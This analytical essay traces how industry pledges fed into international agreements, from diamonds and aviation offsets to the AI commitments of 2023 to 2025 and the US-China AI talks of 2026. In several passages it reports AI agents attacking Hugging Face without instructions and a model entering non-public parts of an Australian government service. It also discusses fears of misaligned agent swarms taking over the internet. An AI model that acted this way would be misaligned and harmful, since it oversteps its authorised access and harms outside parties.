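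The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme began on 1 January 2003. Governments kept the central mechanism of the Antwerp resolution, in which every shipment of rough diamonds travels in a sealed container with an official certificate. They also agreed to trade rough diamonds only with other participants. The industry had proposed an international council on which companies would sit alongside governments, but governments run the Kimberley Process by consensus, with companies and campaign groups as observers. The scheme left the later stages of the trade to the industry, whose members promise on their invoices that the diamonds come from legitimate sources.

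Trial use of certificates probably mattered more than the resolution. In 2000, the Diamond High Council, the trade body in Antwerp, helped Angola and Sierra Leone introduce certificates, so negotiators could see how such documents worked at a real border. Participating states put the scheme, which is not a treaty, into effect through their own laws. In Antwerp, the traders had asked for such laws because they had no power over customs officers.

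### Airlines and carbon-neutral growth

Airlines' influence on the text is clearer. In June 2009, their trade association, IATA, adopted targets to improve fuel efficiency by an average of 1.5% a year until 2020, stop the growth of net emissions from 2020, and halve net emissions from 2005 levels by 2050. The 2020 target allowed flying to keep growing, because airlines could pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset the added emissions.

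In October 2010, the assembly of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, resolved to keep net emissions from international aviation at their 2020 level. The industry pledge made sixteen months earlier had contained the same unusual idea and the same year. The states left out the pledge's promise to halve emissions and set their own fuel-efficiency goal of 2% a year, which they had already discussed in 2009. They made the 2020 goal a collective aspiration that placed no obligation on individual countries, but several governments still registered reservations.

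In 2016, the assembly adopted an offset scheme for airlines, CORSIA, to help meet the goal. Airlines would buy credits to compensate for growth in emissions above a baseline around 2020. Participation would be voluntary for states until 2027, then compulsory for most countries with large aviation industries. IATA had asked governments for a single global offset scheme in 2013. It had good reason to, because the European Union had passed a law to charge airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe. The EU had suspended most of the charge on long-haul flights while it waited for a global deal.

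States had assigned aviation emissions to ICAO in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, so the airlines did not put the subject on the agenda. They did help to choose the target, and governments accepted the one that restrained flying least. When the pandemic cut air traffic in 2020, ICAO also raised the baseline, as IATA wanted, which spared airlines from buying credits as traffic recovered. An industry that supplies the text of an agreement can influence how demanding it is, even if the industry had no part in the decision to negotiate.

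### From the White House to Hiroshima

In AI, the American government was involved in company pledges from the start. President Biden and Vice President Harris convened the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies asked for a further meeting on cybersecurity. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight commitments that those four companies, Amazon, Inflection and Meta agreed to in July.

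Some of these commitments described things companies already did. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside researchers had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The July text lists self-replication among the dangers that companies should test for. The companies had therefore already done some of the drafting and trial use. But the administration secured and announced the commitments, and the published text does not identify who wrote which clause.

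The White House also planned to use the text abroad. It called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations and promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the administration had already consulted several countries about the commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, much as tanker owners had offered TOVALOP as a stopgap before a treaty.

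The G7 began its own work on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, two months before the companies made their promises. On 30 October it published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code is an agreement between governments, but it consists of voluntary guidance for companies. The seven governments themselves promised little beyond developing ways to monitor whether companies followed it.

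Parts of the G7 code plainly come from the White House text. Both call for developers to test for cyber capabilities, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". Both recommend a programme to detect insider threats, in sentences that share a run of twenty identical words. Both call for provenance data that identifies the service or model behind a piece of content but need not identify the user. The White House text also describes the risk that AI could make "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" easier, and the G7 code repeats the list without the comma after "design".

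The language of commitment is a more revealing leftover. The White House text is a list of promises, so it often refers to companies "making this commitment". The G7 code is guidance, and issuing it does not commit anyone, yet it mentions "organizations making these commitments" and, in a passage on testing, uses "commit" where its other sentences use "should". The drafters seem to have adapted a pledge without changing all of its verbs.

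Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July, also wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments and would make them operate globally. Inflection had an interest in presenting its own promises as influential, but the shared wording supports its account.

### Four clauses across four texts

The comparison also includes two later documents, the commitments that sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments. The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with duties in the EU's AI Act. In all four documents, "red-teaming" or a similar term means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training,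 and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Internal and external red-teaming before major releases of models beyond the existing frontier | Internal and independent external testing at several stages, above all before release | Red-teaming for severe and novel threats; risk assessment before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Evaluation of systemic risks, with independent outside evaluators except in specified cases |
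| Security of weights | Access only for staff who need it; insider-threat detection; secure storage | The same measures, with algorithms, servers and datasets added | White House heading repeated; security controls for unreleased weights | Company specifies which attackers its security must stop, including insiders |
| Content provenance | Watermarks or provenance data for audio and visual content | Similar measures for AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Users should be able to recognise AI-generated audio and images; no method named | Left to a separate part of the AI Act |
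| Risk thresholds | None | None, only general advice not to develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks | Company sets its own, and does not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below them | Company sets measurable risk tiers and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable |

The G7 governments mostly added to the list of risks. They asked developers to consider threats to democratic values and human rights, models that train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city. They also added clauses on personal data and intellectual property, which the White House text barely mentioned. These additions made the code broader but not much more precise. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" let companies decide how much of it applies.

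*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy database, includes all eight White House headings in a single paragraph and in the same order, but with some of their content removed. The White House text promised information sharing "among companies and governments", whereas the Seoul text promises only to work toward information sharing. The heading on societal research no longer explicitly mentions bias, discrimination or privacy, and the heading on content no longer mentions watermarking. By 2024, the companies and governments involved treated the old commitments as settled practice and spent most of the new document on thresholds.

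### Where the risk thresholds came from

The thresholds are the part of the international rules most likely to have started in companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability, required stronger safeguards at each one, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The evaluation group that later became METR had promoted the same approach. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, and its guidance for the summit described "responsible capability scaling" as a practice for others to adopt. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed four days before the Seoul summit opened.

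The Seoul commitments made this practice standard for sixteen companies in several countries. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The White House text had no such clause. In the G7 code, governments had told organisations not to build or release systems that pose substantial risks to safety, but had not asked them to define in advance how much risk was too much. The Seoul text follows the structure of company policies more than their wording, since it leaves out Anthropic's levels and the other companies' equivalents. It also sets no actual threshold, as Sloan (2024) pointed out at the time in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*.

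States then took up the idea. The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The company pledge could not have persuaded 27 governments in one day, and the same hosts had organised both announcements. The two documents also depended on each other. The companies' thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements their home governments had joined, but the governments had only agreed to begin working on thresholds. The closing statement of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds.

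The EU code gave company-written thresholds a place in regulation. Its safety and security chapter requires developers that sign to define measurable risk tiers, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds it. Companies that do not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine them if they don't. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. In both places, legislators adopted the framework as a type of document but let each company decide most of its contents, so a state that wanted a common limit would have to write one itself.

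### Copying and parallel drafting

Shared wording shows that language passed from one document to another, but not who passed it on. For the G7 code, it was most likely the American government, which had negotiated the July commitments and then took part in the G7 talks. All seven original signatories also accepted the Seoul commitments. The same companies and some of the same governments were therefore involved repeatedly, and people who work on successive documents tend to reuse their own phrases.

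How much the companies themselves contributed depends on the clause:

- Wording on cyber capabilities, insider threats and provenance passed from the White House text to the G7 code. The match is too close for independent drafting. Whether an official or a company lawyer first wrote the sentences is unknown.
- The eight headings passed from the White House text to the Seoul commitments, again by copying. Companies were repeating promises that most of the leading developers had already made.
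- The idea of a risk threshold passed from company policies to Seoul, and the dates support this. The British government helped it along by requesting and publicising the policies.
- The EU code shares ideas with the earlier texts but little distinctive wording. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and one of these experts, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Parallel drafting by people who knew the earlier texts explains the similarities well enough.

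The EU code would have existed without the pledges, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The G7 had also launched its process before the White House commitments. The companies and the Biden administration supplied a draft when the G7 needed one. Without it, the G7 would probably still have published a code in 2023, though perhaps a vaguer one with less on model weights and insider threats.

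American law followed a similar course. On the day the G7 published its code, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results and the steps they took to protect weights. Within about three months, two of the July promises had thus become legal reporting duties. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the G7 code, which is voluntary, remained in place. When other governments adopt a company's wording, it can survive after the company's own government has dropped it.

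### Hassabis's standards body

In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an institution that would take rules through all of these steps. At the G7 summit in Évian that June, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to form a US-led coalition on AI standards (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the cooperation to exclude China. Hassabis told the leaders that a US-led standards body should work closely with "the international democratic community" (quoted in Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*). Brookings called the offer self-serving but advised the G7 to accept it.

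Hassabis described the body in more detail on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set the benchmarks used to classify models as frontier models, and would test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. At first it would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would create its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

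Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States. Hassabis hoped the American system would then become a starting point for shared international standards. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if one became necessary. Conditional pledges usually lack such a shared body to decide whether their conditions have been met and tell developers when to act.

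Even the 30-day period may not have started with a company. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that the US government had been pressing developers to submit models a month before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other developers and European officials. If a future treaty contains a 30-day testing period, it will be hard to say whether a company or an official thought of it.

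Rival companies were unusually supportive. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) listed Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the backers. Sam Altman called the proposal thoughtful, and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, who two months later accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the proposal "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

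The companies still disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from the start to block dangerous models, like the authority that certifies aircraft. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and deny those that failed to comply access to frontier models and markets. Altman's plan comes closest to an intergovernmental agreement, but it needs states to agree at the outset. Hassabis's plan can begin with one government, so it is easier to start, but other states have less reason to regard the result as theirs.

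Critics objected to the voluntary start and to FINRA as the model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for independent audits and a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Kahn noted that FINRA has a mixed record. A former head of enforcement said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). He did not dispute the need for AI guardrails but disagreed about who should write them.

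Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the White House was reviewing it. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September the three companies were planning to launch their own authority without government oversight. Days later, six American companies signed the White House Accord, which is also voluntary.

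Other governments wanted international oversight but did not agree on its form. Twenty-one countries and the EU issued a joint call for it in late September, as Stan noted, but the call was general enough to fit Hassabis's plan or quite different ones. China had called for a global AI organisation open to all countries rather than one led by the United States, and was promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Beijing is unlikely to accept tests that American companies pay for and an American agency supervises, especially if China is excluded, as Amodei wants.

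Access to the American market was supposed to make foreign companies cooperate. If the United States required every model to pass the tests, a developer in Paris or Shanghai that wanted American customers would have to submit its models, and other regulators might come to rely on the results. Kahn compared this to the way many countries rely on American decisions about the safety of medicines. Kahn also pointed out that this leverage would not apply to a model that a state built for its own military. A private authority without government backing cannot withhold market access. It could still write and try out tests, but until a government adopts them, foreign developers have little reason to submit to them and no state has a reason to defend them in a negotiation.

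## Did the pledges of 2026 bring the United States and China to talks?

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI. The heads of four American developers endorsed slowing down on 12 September, and the two presidents then agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit, which ended on 25 September. Because the presidents had agreed to talks before the developers made their pledges, the pledges could at most have made the talks more urgent or changed what they covered.

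### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). American officials were already interested in an emergency channel because Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed both governments.

The companies made their calls over the next four months. Anthropic published its conditional pledge in June, and OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 28 July, employees and executives of the leading American developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to prepare for a possible slowdown. More than 1,200 AI workers signed it.

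By early September, journalists were reporting that the two governments might hold AI talks within weeks. When a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about this on 7 September, she replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI. The state news agency Xinhua carried her answer in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026).

Five days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

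He also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's essay proposes three steps. The first is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted at once. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the general direction the same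 day, but only governments could carry out the third step.

American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng leading the delegations. They hoped to prepare agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals for the Trump-Xi summit four days later. A trade truce due to expire on 10 November was at the top of the agenda, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

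This meeting explains why both governments later announced a "next exchange" on AI. China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, and their presidents had discussed AI in May.

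Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. At the summit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing followed on Saturday.

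### The two texts and the companies' requests

On AI, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is almost identical to the Chinese text. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House also said the two sides had agreed on the name "super intelligence", but Beijing's text did not use it.

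The companies and their employees had asked for much more than this.

| Request | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with authoritarian governments (Amodei) | "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits | AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| International work on the tools for a slowdown ("Pacing the Frontier") | Nothing | Nothing |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress (Amodei, for developers in democracies) | Nothing | Nothing |
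| Outside evaluators at every frontier developer, who would also report incidents (Amodei) | A channel between governments for incidents; no evaluators | The same |
| Means of verifying compliance (Anthropic and Amodei) | Nothing | Nothing |

The request for talks is the only full match and the least specific item. Neither text restrains a developer. Some gaps are unsurprising, since Amodei had addressed his second step to companies in democracies and would not have expected Beijing to sign it. But the July statement had called for international preparation for a slowdown, and the governments did not even list that as a topic.

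The incident channel is a partial match at best. Amodei wanted evaluators inside companies to report incidents so that outsiders would learn what had gone wrong. A line between governments is mainly useful for preventing a misunderstanding during an incident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared such a line to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow, and warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, Beijing would need to know quickly that Washington had not sent them.

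Observers did not think the summit achieved much on AI. Kelly and colleagues noted that it ended without a formal AI agreement. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). That is a little harsh, because an incident channel would be new. But the presidents had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so the September text mostly added a name and a deadline.

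### What happened in November

The negotiators had left the details for later. In early October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that people involved in the talks on the Chinese side blamed a lack of time. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it listed three subjects for the November exchange:

- **Risk categories.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
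- **Incident reports.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a government that failed to report.
- **Participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

These subjects are more demanding than the September text, which requires only that a channel exist. A duty to report by a deadline, with a consequence for not reporting, would be a real obligation. But the subjects came from the American side. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, and EconoTimes noted that neither was in China's public summary. Both governments wanted to discuss incidents, though the American side had described little beyond prompt warnings.

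Officials were slow to schedule a meeting. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced a date for the exchange.

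Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent was unclear about the scope of their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that it covered "any military decisions" and that it applied to "major" military actions and operations. An AI system's choice of one target among thousands would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second.

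The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm the agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026)). BigGo Finance's headline, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), claims more than either Xinhua's account or Bessent's remarks support.

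By early December, no news report had confirmed that the November exchange had taken place or that the channel was working. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the exchange as planned for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). The governments may have met in private, but the only public results were two matching announcements from September and one American official's description of an understanding on military AI. The presidents' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, offered another chance to set up the channel.

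### What Trump and his officials said about regulation

Trump was willing to talk to China about AI but not to accept limits on it. According to Mills, he said at the September summit that he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation, and he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The headline of *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described officials discussing guardrails with China while the president publicly rejected them.

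EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. But according to the Chinese account, he named super intelligence, farm products and energy at the same meeting as areas for more cooperation.

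A hotline is compatible with the American aim of staying ahead of China, because it does not slow American developers and may prevent a crisis that would. A limit on progress would slow them, and Trump's officials thought a lead over China was itself a form of protection. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American developers had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

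The developers' endorsements therefore did little to widen the range of deals Washington would accept. Their support might have made a limit easier to defend in Congress, but the president had to accept one first, and his public position was much the same in November as in September.

### How the companies' calls looked from Beijing

Chinese officials described the dialogue as a matter between states. On 28 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether a dialogue between the two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and presented the dialogue as part of a stable relationship with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The commerce ministry said the two presidents' consensus had guided the New York consultations.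 Neither ministry mentioned the American companies in these statements.

Beijing would also dislike much of what the companies proposed. Amodei wanted cooperation on AI standards to exclude China, and he promised in his September essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Under the plan, developers in democracies would agree on rules among themselves, while Beijing wanted more countries involved from the start.

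Chinese scholars had already questioned the companies' motives, as in the Fudan University commentary on Anthropic's June pledge, and American critics raised similar suspicions. For Beijing, though, an insincere pledge would have been worse than marketing, because it might have helped Washington hold back Chinese developers while American ones continued.

Other Chinese commentary was more hopeful. 玉渊谭天 interviewed people including a former OpenAI engineer, a core participant in unofficial US–China talks, and California state senator Jerry McNerney. It concluded that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier and that both governments were willing. McNerney suggested that California could try rules first, because the federal government might move slowly. In Caixin, Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.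 American companies had been making promises on that subject since 2023, so Chinese readers were hearing some of the same ideas, even if officials did not credit the companies with them.

### Did the pledges prompt the talks?

The pledges almost certainly did not bring the United States and China to talks. The presidents' decision in May and American interest in an emergency channel both came before any of the companies' calls to slow down. Even the September round was apparently in preparation before Amodei's essay appeared, since journalists were asking about it by 7 September.

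Without the pledges, the two governments would still have decided to discuss AI and had an occasion to do so. Trump and Xi already had a reason to meet because their truce was expiring, and Bessent and He could add AI to their regular trade consultations. These occasions weaken the objection that decisions in principle often come to nothing and that the pledges turned this one into a meeting.

Anthropic did contribute in a different way, by building and disclosing Mythos, which caused alarm. The company had not yet promised to slow down, so such a promise could not have played a part.

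### Did they raise the priority of AI?

The pledges may have pushed AI higher on the agenda, but other events could have done the same. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that AI first came up in the trade consultations in September and that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel at the pre-summit meetings. AI seems to have become more pressing over the summer. The September endorsements came too late to put the subject on the agenda, though they might have encouraged the negotiators to finish. The June pledge and the July statement came early enough to have had more influence.

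| Possible cause | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm over Mythos | Interest in an emergency channel by May | Why an agreement took until September |
| A scheduled summit and an expiring truce | The timing, and why both sides wanted modest results to announce | Why AI was among the subjects |
| The Hugging Face incident | Why the channel is for incidents, and why it seemed urgent after July | Interest in a channel before the incident |
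| The companies' calls | Perhaps some of the attention to AI before the summit | Why neither text restrains developers |
| Public alarm and the midterm elections | Why American politicians wanted to be seen acting | Why Beijing agreed, and why Trump still rejected regulation |

The summit is the best explanation for the timing. Leaders like to end a state visit with an announcement, and a dialogue is easy to agree on. The AI channel was one of several steps meant to keep the relationship stable. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries and extended the trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested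 an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". An incident channel fits that purpose even if no company slows down.

The Hugging Face incident explains the channel better than the pledges do. It gave officials an example of AI agents attacking outsiders without instructions, which is the kind of event a government would want to explain quickly to a rival. Foreign governments also had reason to worry about their own systems. OpenAI later said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. But the incident cannot have prompted the original idea of a channel, because the United States was already interested in one.

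The incident also makes the pledges' influence harder to measure, because it helped prompt Amodei's essay and could have alarmed officials directly.

Public alarm, which the companies helped cause, raises a similar difficulty. A chief executive's warning that AI could take over the internet frightens voters, who then put pressure on politicians. The pledges could therefore have influenced the talks through public opinion. The midterm elections on 3 November would have strengthened that pressure on Trump, but he responded in public by promising to leave regulation alone, which seems unlikely to win over voters who are worried about AI. The midterms also do not explain China's interest in a dialogue, or the presidents' decision to hold one, which they had made nearly six months before the vote.

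The May decision and the scheduled summit suggest that the summit was likely to produce a dialogue and a channel even without the pledges. The higher that likelihood was, the less credit the pledges deserve. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an agreement was 80% without the pledges and 90% with them. Of 100 such summits, 90 would produce an agreement, but 80 would have done so anyway. The pledges would have made the difference in only 10 of the 90, or about 11%. If the chance had been 45% without the pledges and still 90% with them, they would have made the difference in half.

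Officials did not credit the companies with bringing about the talks. Bessent said in November that Trump had directed the dialogue, and Chinese ministries credited the presidents. This is weak evidence against the companies' influence, since officials on both sides had reasons to leave them out. By October, the Trump administration was accusing leading developers of using safety to protect their market position, and Beijing would not want to appear to follow American executives.

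Executives had access to both leaders. Altman, Apple's Tim Cook and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were expected at the state dinner for Xi, and the same group had been in Beijing in May, as Stan reported. An executive could have raised the subject privately on either occasion. But Cook and Huang had chips and trade to discuss, and an invitation to the dinner is poor evidence that any of them changed either government's plans.

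### Did they shape what the governments discussed?

Little in the September agreement can be traced to the pledges. The companies' most distinctive proposals, on the pace of development and on outsiders having continuing access to developers, do not appear in the texts. The shared wording about risks and benefits is too general to show where it came from.

The understanding that Bessent described in November looks closer to a company's position, since Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. But the Shenzhen understanding could easily have grown out of diplomacy between governments. Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, and throughout the autumn Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. American negotiators would also have had little wish to cite Anthropic's refusal, which had led to a dispute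 with the Pentagon.

Companies could have more influence over the unfinished parts, since their safety policies could help the two governments define a major risk or a serious loss of control. Bessent's interest in checking models before release also overlaps with what companies have promised since 2023, although the American government had itself been pressing for early access to models. On both subjects, the older pledges to test models and set risk thresholds are more useful to negotiators than the 2026 calls to slow down.

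Incident reporting would be the easiest place to detect borrowing, because it requires exact terms. Anthropic has proposed that American developers report serious security incidents within 15 days. The same deadline in a US–China agreement would be good evidence of the company's influence, but negotiators would probably choose a much shorter one. Fifteen days may be enough for a company to investigate an accident and inform its regulator, but a government that believes it is under attack might have only hours to decide how to respond.

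## Timing: how early a pledge must come and how long it must last

American developers called for a slowdown in 2026 after Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk, so the calls came too late to start the talks. A pledge can still help while governments negotiate, or after they sign an agreement but before it takes effect. But developers have to hold back until governments act, and a developer with rivals close behind may not be able to wait that long.

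### Three moments for a pledge

Before governments take up an issue, a pledge mainly gives them facts and examples to work with. Anthropic published its safety policy about six weeks before the Bletchley summit, so the British government had a model to recommend to other developers. Nobody is bargaining at this stage, and a company that promises only to test and report gives up little. A company gives up more by promising to hold back a product, because rivals can take its customers and legislators may treat what it has accepted as the minimum for a stricter law.

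Pledges can have more influence during negotiations, when delegations are working out what is feasible and what the other side will accept. But this is also when they weaken a government's bargaining position most. Suppose the US government wants to propose that developers in both countries slow down by a quarter. If American developers have already promised to do so unconditionally, China gets the American slowdown without having to offer anything in return. A conditional pledge avoids this, and so does one that expires. For example, American developers could slow down for six months and extend the slowdown only if Chinese developers joined them.

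Some people would deliberately give up this bargaining power. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China raced ahead regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) relies more on pressure. Salib thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

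The two approaches are compatible if the pressure comes from chip export controls, which developers cannot weaken by slowing down. Slowing down does give up part of their lead, which weakens the American position. But it might also make a joint freeze more acceptable to Beijing, because a freeze would leave China less far behind.

Once governments have signed, the terms are settled, so a company that complies early no longer weakens its own side's negotiating position. The company can cover the period before the law applies, as the tanker owners did by paying claims while states ratified the oil-spill treaties, but it may bear the expense for years before its rivals have to.

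### How long governments took

The table shows the number of calendar months from an industry pledge or proposal to the agreement that followed, and from the agreement to the date it took effect.

| Industry pledge or proposal | Agreement | Months to agreement | Further months until it took effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC industry accepts a limit, September 1986 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
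| DuPont announces a phase-out, March 1988 | London phase-out, June 1990 | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Diamond traders' resolution, July 2000 | Kimberley Process, November 2002 | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Tanker owners' scheme, January 1969 | Civil Liability Convention, November 1969 | 10 | 67 | 77 |
| Cargo owners' scheme, January 1971 | Fund Convention, December 1971 | 11 | 82 | 93 |
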